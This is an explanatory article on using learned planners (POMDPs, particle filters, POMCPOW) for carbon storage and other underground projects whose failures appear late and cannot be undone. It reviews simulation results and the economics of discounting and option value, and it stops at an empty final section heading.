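# AI decision support for carbon storage, groundwater and geological engineering, where failures are late and irreversible

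## Underground projects whose failures come late and cannot be undone

Geological engineers inject fluids into deep rock, pump fluids out of it and bury nuclear waste in it, but they can observe little of that rock directly. A borehole samples only a narrow column, and a seismic survey, which builds a picture from the echoes of sound waves, blurs anything smaller than tens of metres. Engineers have to infer the rest, and they rely on those inferences to decide where to drill, how fast to inject or pump, what to measure and when to stop.

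Researchers now want computers to help with those decisions. A learned planner is a program, trained at least partly on data or simulations, that recommends a sequence of actions. These programs do best where they can try something, see the result and try again many thousands of times. Underground, the harm from a bad decision may take decades or centuries to appear, and by then it may be impossible to repair.

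### Storing carbon dioxide in deep rock

The carbon dioxide comes from a power station, a factory or a plant that draws it out of the air. An operator compresses it and pumps it down a well into porous rock, usually sandstone, whose pores hold either salty water (a saline aquifer) or the oil or gas left in a depleted field. Below about 800 metres, heat and pressure keep the carbon dioxide dense, so far more of it fits in the same space. It is still lighter than brine, so it rises until it meets the caprock, a low-permeability layer of shale or salt that stops it from rising further.

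Injected gas spreads under the caprock as a plume, and the rise in pressure travels further than the plume does. After injection stops, the pressure can take from a few months to hundreds of years to settle, according to *Deep Geological Storage of CO2 on the UK Continental Shelf* (2023), by the UK's former energy department, BEIS.

Several processes trap the gas underground, at very different speeds. For the first few decades, the caprock provides most of the trapping. As the plume moves, small pockets of gas break off and stick in the pores behind it. Some of the gas dissolves into the brine, which becomes heavier and sinks. Some eventually reacts with the rock to form solid minerals, which may take decades, centuries or millennia. The amount of gas that could still escape therefore shrinks over time, which is the best physical reason to expect an old store to be safer than a young one.

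The main failure is leakage, which regulators usually define as carbon dioxide leaving the body of rock set aside to hold it, whether or not any reaches the air. It can escape through a weak patch of caprock, up a fault or fracture (including one opened by the injection pressure), sideways past the edge of the structure, or up a well. Wells cause the most concern because old ones, called legacy wells, are often poorly sealed or unmapped, and because carbon dioxide mixed with water forms a weak acid that corrodes well materials. A depleted gas field has a caprock that has already held gas for a very long time, but drillers have made holes in it. A saline aquifer has fewer holes, but its caprock is less familiar.

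The options for dealing with a leak depend on its path. An operator can plug a leaking well with cement by drilling a second well to meet it, and BEIS allows up to six months for that. A leaking fault is much harder to deal with because gas will probably flow around any plug. Engineers can only try to reduce the flow by injecting elsewhere, stopping injection altogether or pumping out brine to lower the pressure. In its "reasonable worst case", BEIS assumes that a large leak through a big fault shows up on a survey within five years and lasts 25 years, and that a small one lasts 100 years. The 100 years is a cap, because nobody knows what happens after that.

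The expected losses are small. For two typical offshore sites, BEIS calculates that more than 99.9% of the gas stays put through 25 years of injection and the century that follows. A longer view comes from the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), a group of twelve oil companies with an obvious stake in the answer. Its *Geological storage post-injection risk and liability* (2026) reproduces results from a 2018 model by Alcalde and colleagues that runs for 10,000 years:

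| Type of site (base case) | Leaked by year 100 | Leaked by year 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore, well regulated | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Onshore, well regulated | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| Onshore, poorly regulated | 6.7% | 11.3% |

More than half of the loss at the poorly regulated site comes in the first century, while about 96% of the loss at the well-regulated onshore site comes later. So the better the site, the longer it takes to get evidence of how good it is. The base case uses values that experts picked. When the modellers instead drew values at random from the whole plausible range, the median loss at the well-regulated onshore site was 8.2%, about four times the base-case figure.

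### Pumping and cleaning groundwater

Groundwater projects are closer to the surface, and a failure often threatens drinking water. When solvents, fuel or metals have contaminated an aquifer, the standard remedy is pump-and-treat, which means pumping the water out, cleaning it and usually injecting it back. It mainly fails when pollution gets past the wells or comes back. Pollution comes back because some of it seeped into layers of clay, where water barely moves, in the years before anyone noticed the spill. Pumping flushes the sand fairly quickly, but the clay keeps releasing the contaminant for decades. The concentration can therefore climb again in the months or years after samples look clean and the operator switches off the pumps. By then, the operator often has to either pump for decades more or give up the aquifer.

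Pumping groundwater for supply can cause a different failure, compaction. Water in the pores carries part of the weight of the ground above. When wells lower the water pressure, the grains have to carry more of that weight, so clay layers compact and the land surface sinks. Clay drains slowly, so the sinking can continue for years after water levels stop falling. Most of the compaction, and the storage space lost with it, is permanent even if the aquifer is refilled.

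### Geothermal wells, fluid disposal and nuclear waste

Some geothermal projects force water into hot, tight rock to open cracks, then circulate water through them to bring up heat. Oil companies also inject large volumes of waste brine underground. In both cases the main failure is an earthquake. Higher fluid pressure inside a fault reduces the friction that holds its two sides together, so a fault that was already close to slipping may slip. The first tremors can come within hours or after years. Operators can slow or stop injection, but this cannot undo an earthquake, and tremors can continue afterward because the pressure is still spreading. A magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck Pohang, South Korea, in 2017 after injection for a geothermal project.

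A deep nuclear waste repository is the extreme case. It holds spent fuel in metal canisters, surrounded by barriers such as clay, hundreds of metres underground. It fails if the canisters corrode and groundwater carries radioactive material towards the surface. Safety studies cover thousands to hundreds of thousands of years. Workers can remove a canister while the tunnels are open, but after closure they would have to mine for it and would need to know it was there.

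### Physical, practical and institutional irreversibility

"Irreversible" covers three rather different situations, and they call for different precautions.

Harm is physically irreversible when no amount of money can restore the earlier state, so the only defence is to prevent it. Examples include compacted clay and a fault that has slipped.

A failure is practically irreversible when a repair is possible in principle but would cost too much, take too long or do more damage than the failure itself. Carbon dioxide storage is mostly irreversible in this sense. An operator could pump some of the gas back out, but the gas trapped in the pores would stay behind, so the trapping that makes a store safe also makes it hard to empty. Pumping out brine to relieve pressure would probably take several years to set up unless the operator had planned for it. OGCI notes that some legacy wells can no longer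 be accessed without a complicated re-entry operation. BEIS assumes no repair for seeps of less than a tonne a day, because the work might be riskier than the leak.

A failure is institutionally irreversible when the repair is affordable but nobody is left to do it. In *Geologic Sequestration of Carbon Dioxide in Deep Saline Formations* (2025), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cites a national dataset of 117,672 unplugged "orphaned" oil and gas wells in 27 states, and an estimate that the true number is between 300,000 and 800,000. Plugging a well is ordinary work for a drilling crew, but the companies responsible for these wells are gone, and in parts of the country no one knows where the wells are. A storage project has to outlast its operator by far longer than these wells did, so some governments have rules for taking over the liability.

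### Observation delay

Observation delay is the time between a decision and the first sign that it has caused a failure. It hinders a learning program more than it hinders a human engineer, who can draw on a general understanding of rock gained elsewhere.

Some arithmetic shows the size of it. Fotias and Gaganis (2026), in *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation*, trained a program to set the rates of eleven wells at a simulated store. It makes a decision every two years, 20 times. One complete run is thus 40 years of operation. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, commonly needs thousands of runs. A real site would supply one, and it would finish before the post-injection period had even begun. (That is the stretch of years after injection stops, when the plume still moves and somebody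 has to watch it.)

Other sites also provide little experience for a program to draw on. No large commercial storage project is close to its post-injection period, according to OGCI, although a German pilot at Ketzin has reached it. OGCI expects the yearly risk to be highest during injection and to fall afterwards, which is plausible given how trapping works. But the post-injection period is far longer, and there is almost no record of it.

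Some feedback arrives early, because gauges in the wells report pressure continuously and repeated seismic surveys track the plume. Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited*, make roughly the right distinction between forecasts of pressure and plume movement, which operators can check as they go, and containment over decades to centuries, which cannot be verified within any research programme. They contrast this with weather forecasting, where forecasters can check their predictions against millions of daily outcomes. Underground projects provide only a handful, and so many things change at a site at once that it is hard to tell which decision caused what. Early measurements are also only indirect evidence of containment, since pressure readings could match predictions for forty years while the plume moves slowly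 towards an unmapped well.

The delay is worse for some projects than for others. A geothermal operator learns about heat and flow while the plant is running, and small tremors may give some warning of larger ones. No one now alive will get useful feedback on the long-term safety of a repository.

The usual way around the delay is to use a simulator, a physics-based program that computes how fluids, pressure or heat move underground. It can run through centuries in hours and produce as many leaks as a planner needs to learn from. What the planner learns applies to the real site only to the extent that the simulator is accurate, and there is some reason to doubt that accuracy. In the FluidFlower exercise, which inspired the carbon storage dataset *FlowersBench* (2026), nine research groups forecast how carbon dioxide would move through a laboratory model. Menke and colleagues report that the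 groups' uncertainty ranges did not overlap for most of the quantities forecast. Several groups must therefore have been overconfident, even though they all knew the model's layout.

### Predicting, recommending and detecting

People use "AI" for three separate jobs in this field, and a program's skill at one is weak evidence of its skill at the others.

AI is most commonly used in these projects for prediction. Engineers train a surrogate, which is a neural network or other fast model, to imitate a slow simulator, then use it to predict, for example, where the plume will be in 2060 at a given injection rate. They can score the surrogate against the simulator straight away, but applying it to a site whose geological structure is unlike anything in its training data is difficult. *FlowersBench* addresses this problem.

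A learned planner recommends actions, and its recommendations are harder to score than predictions because a site shows only the outcome of the action taken, not what the alternatives would have led to. If the planner uses a surrogate model to evaluate plans, its search can also favor the plans that the surrogate wrongly rates as good.

The third job is detecting trouble, where a program monitors the measurements and raises an alarm. It can wear people out with false alarms, or overconfidently classify the rare reading that matters as harmless. Engineers have very few real leaks with which to measure the second error properly.

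Published planners have mostly been tested in simulation. In *Optimizing Carbon Storage Operations for Long-Term Safety*, Wang, Corso and colleagues (2023) had a planner choose well locations in a simulated aquifer and measured how much CO2 escaped during 30 years of injection and the 500 years after it. They argue that physical experiments would take years and still cover too few situations to show whether a strategy is robust. That is reasonable, but how the planner would perform on real rock remains unknown. Fotias and Gaganis explicitly discuss this "reality gap" between the models used for training and the true reservoir, but in their own tests another simulation stands in for the true reservoir.

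Field trials of a learned planner at a carbon storage site are hard to find. The clearest real use of AI for planning wells comes from oil production. Equinor (2026), the Norwegian energy company, says its software generates thousands of possible well and field layouts, from which its experts pick the best. For the third phase of the Johan Sverdrup field, the company says the software found a layout that no one had considered and saved the partners $12 million. The petroleum engineers' journal JPT reports that this phase consists of seven oil production wells and one water injection well, with the extra production due in the last quarter of 2027. Even in oil production, where a poor well is evident soon after it opens, the result of this plan is not yet known.

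## Describing the decision so that a computer can plan it

Before a program can plan a storage site, somebody has to write down what might be underground, what the operator can do about it, what the instruments would show in each case and how good or bad each outcome would be. The usual format is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical description of a series of decisions made when the true state is hidden. Wang and colleagues used one to place wells, and Fotias and Gaganis used one to set injection rates.

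### The parts of a POMDP

The state is everything about the site that affects what happens next, such as the shape and porosity of the rock and the location of the gas. The planner never has direct access to it. In Fotias and Gaganis's model, the state includes the pressure and gas content throughout the reservoir, but the program has to rely mainly on readings at the wells.

At each step the planner picks an action, such as drilling a well or changing the injection rate. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state. For underground projects, this model is normally a simulator. The planner then receives an observation, such as a pressure reading, and an observation model gives the probability of that reading in each possible state. A reward function scores the step. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward over the whole project, usually with later rewards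 counting for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on the site's earlier history. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a modeller can include in the state anything from the past that still matters.

Since the state is hidden, the planner assigns a probability to each possible state. This set of probabilities is called a belief. It sums up everything useful in the history of actions and readings, so the planner can discard the history. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each belief.

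This arrangement lets the planner account for the value of measurements. A survey updates the belief about the rock without changing the rock itself, and a better belief can lead to better actions later. An optimiser that works from a single fixed map of the site would assign no value to a survey.

### Updating the belief

After each action *a* and observation *o*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into a new one, *b′*:

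b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts how probable the new state *s′* is after the action. It uses the transition model *T* to add up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving at *s′* from the states *s* that the planner considered possible. The factor *O* corrects this prediction by the probability of getting the actual reading if *s′* were true. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results so that they add up to one.

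Suppose a planner gives a 70% chance to a large trap under the caprock and 30% to a small one. A survey then produces a reading that would occur 20% of the time over a large trap and 60% of the time over a small one. Multiplying each trap's initial chance by the chance of the reading gives 0.14 and 0.18. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 44% for the large trap and 56% for the small one, so the small trap is now more likely.

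A person can do this calculation by hand for two possible states, but a rock formation has too many possible arrangements, so most planners approximate the belief with a particle filter. The filter keeps a sample of possible states, called particles, each of which is a complete guess at the site. When a new reading arrives, the filter runs every particle through the simulator and weights it by how well it fits the reading. It then draws a new set at random in proportion to the weights, which duplicates the particles that fit and drops most of those that don't.

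### The spillpoint model

*A POMDP Model for Safe Geological Carbon Sequestration* (Corso, Zechner and colleagues, 2022) presents a deliberately small storage problem as a test bed. A realistic simulator may take hours to compute a single transition, and a planner needs thousands of transitions, so the model is limited to one physical force, buoyancy, and a two-dimensional slice of rock.

The underside of the caprock is a curve whose height at horizontal position *x*, from 0 to 1, is

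h(x) = A sin(5πx) + B sin(πx) + Cx

The first term makes three humps, the second raises the middle of the slice, and the third tilts the whole slice up towards the right. Depending on the sizes of A, B and C, the side humps can be large traps or barely exist. Those three numbers and the porosity describe the whole reservoir. The planner starts with only a range for each, in which all values are equally likely.

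Injected gas rises and collects under a hump, which traps it. When the trap is full, gas passes the spillpoint that connects it to the neighbouring trap and starts to fill that one. If the neighbouring trap is already full, the two merge into one larger trap. The slice has a fault at each end, and any gas that spills into a fault counts as leaked. The same volume of gas can therefore stay trapped in one reservoir and leak from another that looks similar at the well.

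The planner has four kinds of action:

- drill the injection well at one of nine positions, which reveals the height of the caprock there;
- inject at a low or a high rate;
- observe the caprock height and the thickness of the gas at three or seven positions, with a small random error;
- stop the project.

An observation at a position with no gas returns zero for both measurements and reveals nothing about the shape of the rock. So the planner has to inject some gas before a survey can provide much information.

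The reward for each step has four parts:

- minus 1,000 if any gas leaks during the step;
- minus 1,000 for each unit of volume that leaks;
- plus 100 for each unit of volume trapped;
- minus 0.1 for each position observed.

Even the smallest leak cancels the reward for trapping ten units of gas. A full survey of seven positions deducts only 0.7 points, so a sensible planner should survey often under this scoring.

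### How POMCPOW searches

The test used POMCPOW, a general-purpose planning algorithm from *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017). It builds a tree of possible futures from simulated runs. In each run, it draws a state from the belief, tries an action, uses the simulator to generate the next state and a plausible reading, then tries another action from there, and so on until it can estimate the total reward. It does many runs (5,000 per decision in the storage test), favoring actions that have scored well or that it has seldom tried. Then it takes the action with the highest average reward.

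A simulated measurement on a continuous scale, such as a gas thickness of 0.1374, will almost never come up twice, so every run would start a new branch and the tree would never get more than one layer deep. POMCPOW prevents this with progressive widening, which caps the number of branches at *kN^α* after *N* visits. With the settings in the storage test, an action tried 1,000 times can have about 79 branches for different readings. Further runs have to reuse one of those branches, which lets the tree grow deeper.

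Capping the number of branches isn't enough. Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a slightly modified version of an earlier type of planner with the same cap still ends up with a single particle on each branch. A single particle represents no uncertainty, so the search treats the next reading as if it will resolve everything for free, which makes a survey appear not worth its cost. POMCPOW instead lets many particles share a branch and weights each by how well it fits that branch's reading.

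One of their tests was a submarine hunt in which using active sonar finds the enemy but also alerts it. Over 1,000 games, POMCPOW averaged 69.2 points and the earlier type of planner averaged 28.3, about the same as a method that ignores the value of information.

### Five methods on ten reservoirs

Corso and colleagues drew ten reservoirs at random and ran five methods on each. The random method chose actions at random and shut down if it detected a leak. The "best guess" method picked one reservoir shape that matched a single measurement and planned the injection as if that shape were correct. The fixed schedule, meant to represent an expert's rule, made an observation every three steps and kept injecting as long as its belief showed no possibility of a leak. The last two methods both used POMCPOW but updated the belief in different ways.

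| Method | Reservoirs that leaked | Capacity filled | Observations per run | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 8% | 4.6 | −104 |
| Best guess | 50% | 70% | 0 | −516 |
| Fixed schedule | 10% | 82% | 42.7 | −98 |
| POMCPOW, basic particle filter | 20% | 58% | 1.2 | −2,811 |
| POMCPOW, improved filter | 0% | 27% | 3.0 | 2.24 |

The best-guess result is the most useful one for an engineer. The method searched carefully for the best injection plan for a single assumed reservoir, but half of the real reservoirs differed from it enough to leak. This is a strong reason to plan over a belief, whichever algorithm is used.

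The case for POMCPOW over the expert's rule is much weaker. POMCPOW with the improved filter has the top score and no leaks, but it left almost three quarters of the available space empty. The fixed schedule stored about three times as much. Their scores differ by 100 points, which is the effect of a single leak averaged over ten runs. Without that one leak, the two methods would have scored about the same, and ten reservoirs are far too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

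It is also odd that the winner observed so little when observations were so cheap. Corso and colleagues describe it as conservative. This may be because a survey helps only several steps later, when the planner can safely inject more, and a search of 5,000 runs may not reach that far often enough for the benefit to affect its choice.

### Particle depletion

The two versions of POMCPOW used the same search, so their different results come from the belief update. The basic filter did far worse with 2,000 particles than the improved one did with only 200.

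Corso and colleagues blame particle depletion, which *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) defines as a small number of particles holding most of the weight. Resampling then fills the set with copies of those few particles. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026) point out in *Belief Embedding Tree Search* that resampling never adds a state that the set did not already contain, so the loss builds up with each update.

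More accurate instruments make a particle filter more likely to run out of particles that fit the data. Suppose each independent reading is precise enough to rule out 95% of the particles. Three such readings leave one in 8,000, so a filter that started with 2,000 probably has none left that fit. It still has to resample, so it copies the particles that fit least badly, even though they are wrong.

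This makes the planner overconfident, because it measures its uncertainty by how much the particles differ. If all two thousand are copies of the same wrong reservoir, they don't differ at all. If gas stays in place in that reservoir, the planner estimates a zero chance of a leak and has no reason to slow down or look again. The expert's rule seems to have failed in a similar way in its one bad case, since it injected only while its belief ruled out a leak.

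Each of the two leaks under the basic filter lowered the score by about 14,000 points, compared with roughly 1,000 for each leak under the best-guess method. The 1,000-point penalty applies in every step with a leak, so the planner probably kept injecting for many steps after the first gas escaped, even though the sensors were detecting the leak. A depleted filter could explain this. If no particle allows for a leak, none matches the sensor readings, and the update can't shift weight to a correct one.

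The improved filter uses sequential importance resampling, which keeps proposing new reservoirs instead of reusing old ones. It looks for candidates similar to those that fit and checks them against every measurement so far. It also draws half of each new batch from the original ranges, so a possibility that has dropped out can come back. The filter repeats this process until at least half of the particles are distinct or it reaches the limit of one minute of computing time per update.

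That works for a reservoir described by four numbers. A realistic porosity map has thousands of unknowns, and the number of particles needed to avoid depletion grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Solinas and colleagues try a newer remedy, in which a neural network stores the belief in compressed form and generates fresh particles at every step. Their planner performed best or close to best on six versions of standard benchmark puzzles, none of which involved real geology. They warn that the belief can still collapse in a single update when a very precise reading arrives in a situation far from the training data. The first, unexpected sign of a real leak might be such a reading.

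### Later results on the same model

Stanford researchers have since run better planners on the spillpoint model. In *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022), Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer replaced the leak penalties with a rule that allowed no leakage. Their best planner averaged 4.19 points over ten runs, compared with the earlier 2.24, with an average leak cost of 0.001.

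A low average leak cost can still mean frequent small leaks, so the extra storage may be riskier than it looks. In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) ran one of the same planners and a modified version of it, and counted the runs that broke the rule. The average leak cost was again 0.001, but tiny leaks occurred in 80% of the runs with one version and 90% with the other.

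In *ConstrainedZero*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate the chance of failure and allowed a 5% chance of a leak. Over 100 runs, 5% leaked, matching the limit. The result depended heavily on the details of the algorithm. When they kept the limit fixed instead of adjusting it during the search, 69% of runs leaked, and when they removed the trained network, all of them did. A version that chose actions only by the estimated chance of failure never leaked but scored exactly zero, presumably because it never stored anything.

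Even with a good filter, the planner may not use all the information the filter holds. The network in ConstrainedZero receives only the mean and standard deviation of the particles. Solinas and colleagues use a small example to show why this can mislead. Two places may each hold a hidden object. In one belief, exactly one of them does, and in the other, either both do or neither does. The means and standard deviations are identical, so the network has to treat the two beliefs alike. Underground, the same summary could not distinguish "one of these two faults leaks" from "both leak or neither does", even though the right injection plan may well differ.

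### What the model leaves out

The spillpoint model's largest omission is pressure. *Impact of pressure dissipation on fluid injection into layered aquifers* (2019) identifies two physical limits on how much an aquifer can hold: the spread of the gas and the build-up of pressure. The model includes only the first, so its planner can inject at the high rate for as long as there is room, without any simulated rock cracking or fault slipping.

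Legacy wells are also missing, since gas can escape only at the two ends of the slice. At a real site, an old well may go through the top of a hump, where the gas collects, because oil and gas drillers look for the same high points.

The spillpoint model also leaves out the slow trapping processes that make a store safer with age. *Streamline-Based Simulation of Carbon Dioxide Sequestration in Saline Aquifers* (2020) follows some of them for 2,000 years after injection. Leaving them out means the model overestimates risk in the distant future, although it underestimates the risks from wells and pressure.

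A better belief update cannot make up for these gaps, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among the states that the modeller included. If none of those states includes a leaking well, the probability of one stays at zero, whatever the readings are. This is called model misspecification, in which the real site behaves in a way that no version of the model allows.

The model also removes the observation delay. Leaks can happen only at the two ends of the slice, where sensors detect them without error, at every step and at no cost. Nilsen, Lie and colleagues, in *Spill-Point Analysis and Structural Trapping Capacity in Saline Aquifers using MRST-co2lab*, developed the underlying method to help estimate outcomes over thousands of years, but Corso and colleagues use it to move the gas to its final position within a single step. The operator therefore learns of a leak in the same step as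 the injection that caused it, which is why even the random method could shut down before doing much damage.

When readings arrive late, as with a seismic survey that takes months to process, the problem is still a POMDP, as *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (2024) explains. If the length of the delay is unpredictable, the modeller can expand the hidden state to include readings that have not yet arrived. However, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) notes that this makes the state and observation spaces exponentially larger.

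The more serious delay underground is physical, because the gas may take decades to reach any instrument. The existing mathematics can represent this delay if the simulator moves the gas at a realistic speed. Wang and colleagues did this in 500-year simulations with noisy measurements, using a three-dimensional successor to the spillpoint model. In their ten test cases, letting the planner place a monitoring well cut the average leak from 1.6 to 0.9 million tonnes.

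A planner has to give enough weight to consequences far in the future. The spillpoint model uses a discount factor of 0.9 per step, so the 1,000-point penalty for a leak 50 steps ahead counts for only about five points.

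## Setting the goal when harm is late and permanent

A planner with a perfect model of the rock would still neglect a late leak if its goal gave that leak almost no weight. Someone has to decide how much a leak in year 500 matters compared with a tonne of gas stored today, because this can't be determined from geology. Designers have three main tools for making a planner account for late leaks: a penalty for leaking, a value for keeping options open, and a limit on the chance of a leak. A long delay before a leak weakens the first two much more than the third.

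At a hypothetical site, injecting at full scale straight away gains 100 points if the site is sound and loses 1,000 if it leaks. Engineers put the chance of a leak at 5%, so the expected value of injecting this way is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 points.

### A penalty shrinks with time

A penalty allows a large enough expected benefit to outweigh the risk of a leak. At these figures, injecting scores better than not injecting whenever the chance of a leak is below about 9%, so whoever set the penalty at 1,000 also accepted a risk of up to about 9%, probably without calculating it.

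The price also falls the longer the leak takes to appear, because most planners count later rewards and penalties for less. At an annual discount rate *r*, a harm *H* in year *t* counts as H / (1 + r)ᵗ. A harm of 1,000 then counts as follows:

| Discount rate | In year 30 | In year 100 | In year 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 742 | 370 | 6.9 |
| 3% | 412 | 52 | 0.0004 |
| 3.5% | 356 | 32 | 0.00003 |

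If the leak at the invented site would come in year 100, a 3% discount rate raises the expected value of injecting from 45 to 92.4. If the leak would come in year 500, the value is 95.0, the same as if leaking did no harm.

Planning software often discounts more steeply than this. The spillpoint model's factor of 0.9 per step would amount to 5.4% a year if each step lasted two years, as in Fotias and Gaganis's planner. Programmers choose such factors partly for convenience, since a low factor keeps the total reward finite and lets the search stop early. But the factor also determines how much effects on future people count in the plan, even if nobody intended it to.

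Raising the penalty does not solve the problem of discounting. To make a harm in year 500 count in full at a 3% annual discount rate, a designer would have to multiply the penalty by 2.6 million. The same penalty would apply to a leak in year 5, so the planner would never inject anything.

### Which rate to use

The British government publishes the reasoning behind its rate, which makes it a useful example. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review, sets out the formula, a version of what economists call the Ramsey rule:

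r = δ + μg + L

Here δ is pure time preference, the discount applied to an outcome only because it comes later. *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. *L* allows for catastrophe. At the time of the review, the figures were 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%.

The government cut the headline discount rate to 3% in 2026. The University of York (2026), whose research led to the change, says it gives more weight to long-term environmental preservation, among other things. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the official guide to appraising projects, has included the new approach to discounting since October 2026. Moving from a constant 3.5% to a constant 3% raises the weight of a harm a century away by about 60%. It raises the weight of a harm in year 500 elevenfold, but that weight is still negligible.

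Each part of the formula has a different justification, and some of them suit underground harm badly.

The growth term rests on the idea that our descendants will be richer, so a given loss will hurt them less. That is fair if money can make up for the loss. But wealth may not help much if an aquifer is ruined for good, and richer people may well value clean groundwater more. If its value rose in line with income, the harm would grow by 2% a year, which would cancel the growth term and lower the effective rate from 3.5% to 1.5%.

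Allowing for catastrophic risk makes sense when assessing a road or a hospital. Taken literally, though, a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes the outcome irrelevant leaves a 37% chance that the outcome still matters after a century and less than 1% after 500 years. That is a very pessimistic assumption for a safety calculation, and the gas will keep moving whatever happens to the government that licensed its storage.

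Pure time preference is the hardest part of the discount rate to defend, since it gives a harm less weight only because the victim lives later. Its defenders reply that people prefer benefits sooner and that a government should respect this. According to the review, analysts of very long projects also calculate results with δ, the rate of pure time preference, set to zero.

Even someone who accepts all three terms has a good argument for a rate that declines over time, because nobody knows the right rate for the distant future. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Averaging the two discounted values, a harm of 1,000 counts as 189 in year 100 and 3.5 in year 500, far more than at a steady 3%. By then almost all of the average comes from the 1% case, so the effective rate falls toward 1%. Under the British rules, the rate falls for projects of more than 30 years.

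One argument against very low discount rates is opportunity cost. A pound invested at 3% above inflation becomes 19 pounds in a century, so it may be better to set aside a repair fund than to spend heavily on preventing a distant leak. This works for a leaking well that somebody can plug, provided the fund and its trustees last that long, but not for harm that money cannot repair.

The other objection is that, with almost no discounting, speculative harms spread over thousands of years can outweigh any benefit today. A planner might then refuse to store carbon dioxide that would otherwise go straight into the air. This is a fair warning, but it mostly applies to a goal that counts the damage from leaks and omits the lasting damage from carbon dioxide in the air. A planner that gives full weight to late leaks should give full weight to that damage too.

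A constant 3% discount rate still seems a poor choice for permanent harm more than a century away. A lower or declining rate is better, but even then the planner trades a leak against tonnes stored, using whatever weight the designer chose.

### Keeping options open

Economists faced a similar problem when valuing wilderness. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* each showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a decision is permanent and its consequences are uncertain. The extra value of waiting is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

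Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a compact version of the model. An owner can develop a piece of land now or later, and development is permanent. The future benefit depends on an unknown θ, which the owner learns at the start of the second period. Let B₁(0) be the benefit of leaving the land alone in the first period. Let B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) be the second-period benefits without and with development. An owner who waits and then decides with the new information can expect

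V = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

where E means the average over the possible values of θ. An owner who waits but ignores the information has to choose by averages:

V* = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The quasi-option value is V − V*. It is never negative, because choosing after seeing the answer is at least as good as choosing before.

Suppose the operator of the invented site can run a pilot first. If the site is sound, a pilot followed by full injection gains 90, a little less than before because of the delay. If the site would leak and the pilot reveals this in time, the operator stops and loses 50. If the pilot doesn't reveal it in time, the operator goes ahead with full injection and loses 1,000.

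If the pilot catches every leak, the expected value is 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 50 = 83. If it catches none, the expected value is 35.5, which is worse than the 45 from injecting immediately. Each extra percentage point of leaks caught adds 0.475, so the pilot breaks even with immediate injection when it catches 20% of them.

The quasi-option value of a perfect pilot is 83 − 35.5 = 47.5, assuming that stopping after an uninformative pilot would also lose money. The delay costs 9.5 on average, so the pilot's net advantage over injecting immediately is 38.

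Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's theory of business investment. Quasi-option value is the value of learning given that one waits (47.5 here), while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of waiting when one can learn (38). An operator deciding whether to pay for a pilot needs the second number. Fisher argued that the two values are identical, but his algebra holds only if waiting is the better choice even for someone who learns nothing. That condition fails here because waiting without learning is worth 35.5 and acting now is worth 45.

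A planner that works from a belief already counts the value of learning, so adding a separate bonus for flexibility would count that value twice.

### The warning has to come before the commitment

Fisher's model assumes that the decision-maker learns the full truth at the start of the second period, but for underground injection, this may not happen until a century after the operator has finished injecting.

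If leaks at the invented site take 100 years on average to show, with the same chance of showing each year, a five-year pilot would catch about 5% of them. The pilot would have to run for about 22 years to catch the 20% needed to break even, not counting the extra cost of such a long delay. Waiting longer is useful only if the site produces evidence during the wait.

A pilot can also be too small to be informative. In the spillpoint model, gas leaks only after the traps have filled, so a pilot plume could stay trapped under a hump and provide no information about the fault at the edge. Pressure is a more promising signal because it travels ahead of the gas.

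The safer the site, the harder it is to justify a pilot this way. If the chance of a leak were 2% instead of 5%, the pilot would need to catch 52% of leaks to break even. At 1%, even a perfect pilot would score 88.6, against 89 for immediate injection. These figures also assume no false alarms. If a false alarm turned the gain of 90 into a loss of 50, then at the original 5% leak chance, a pilot that caught every leak would still be worse than immediate injection if it wrongly rejected more than 29% of sound sites.

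Discounting can remove the benefit altogether. If the leak again comes in year 100 and the discount rate is 3%, immediate injection is worth 92.4, while the perfect pilot is still worth 83 because its costs all come early. The warning prevents a loss that the planner counts as only 52, about the same as the 50 it costs to stop. Quasi-option value therefore can't correct for a goal that has already discounted the harm to almost nothing.

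Waiting may also have irreversible effects. A factory that has nowhere to send its carbon dioxide during a ten-year pilot will probably release it. The penalty for delay, which the example sets at 10 points, should include that damage.

The theory's original results cover only all-or-nothing choices or benefits that rise in proportion to the investment, but an operator can inject at any rate in between. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised. It can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. For underground work, this probably means preferring plans that operators can adjust in response to early evidence, such as starting at a low rate or drilling a brine-extraction well before anyone needs it.

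### A limit on the chance of failure

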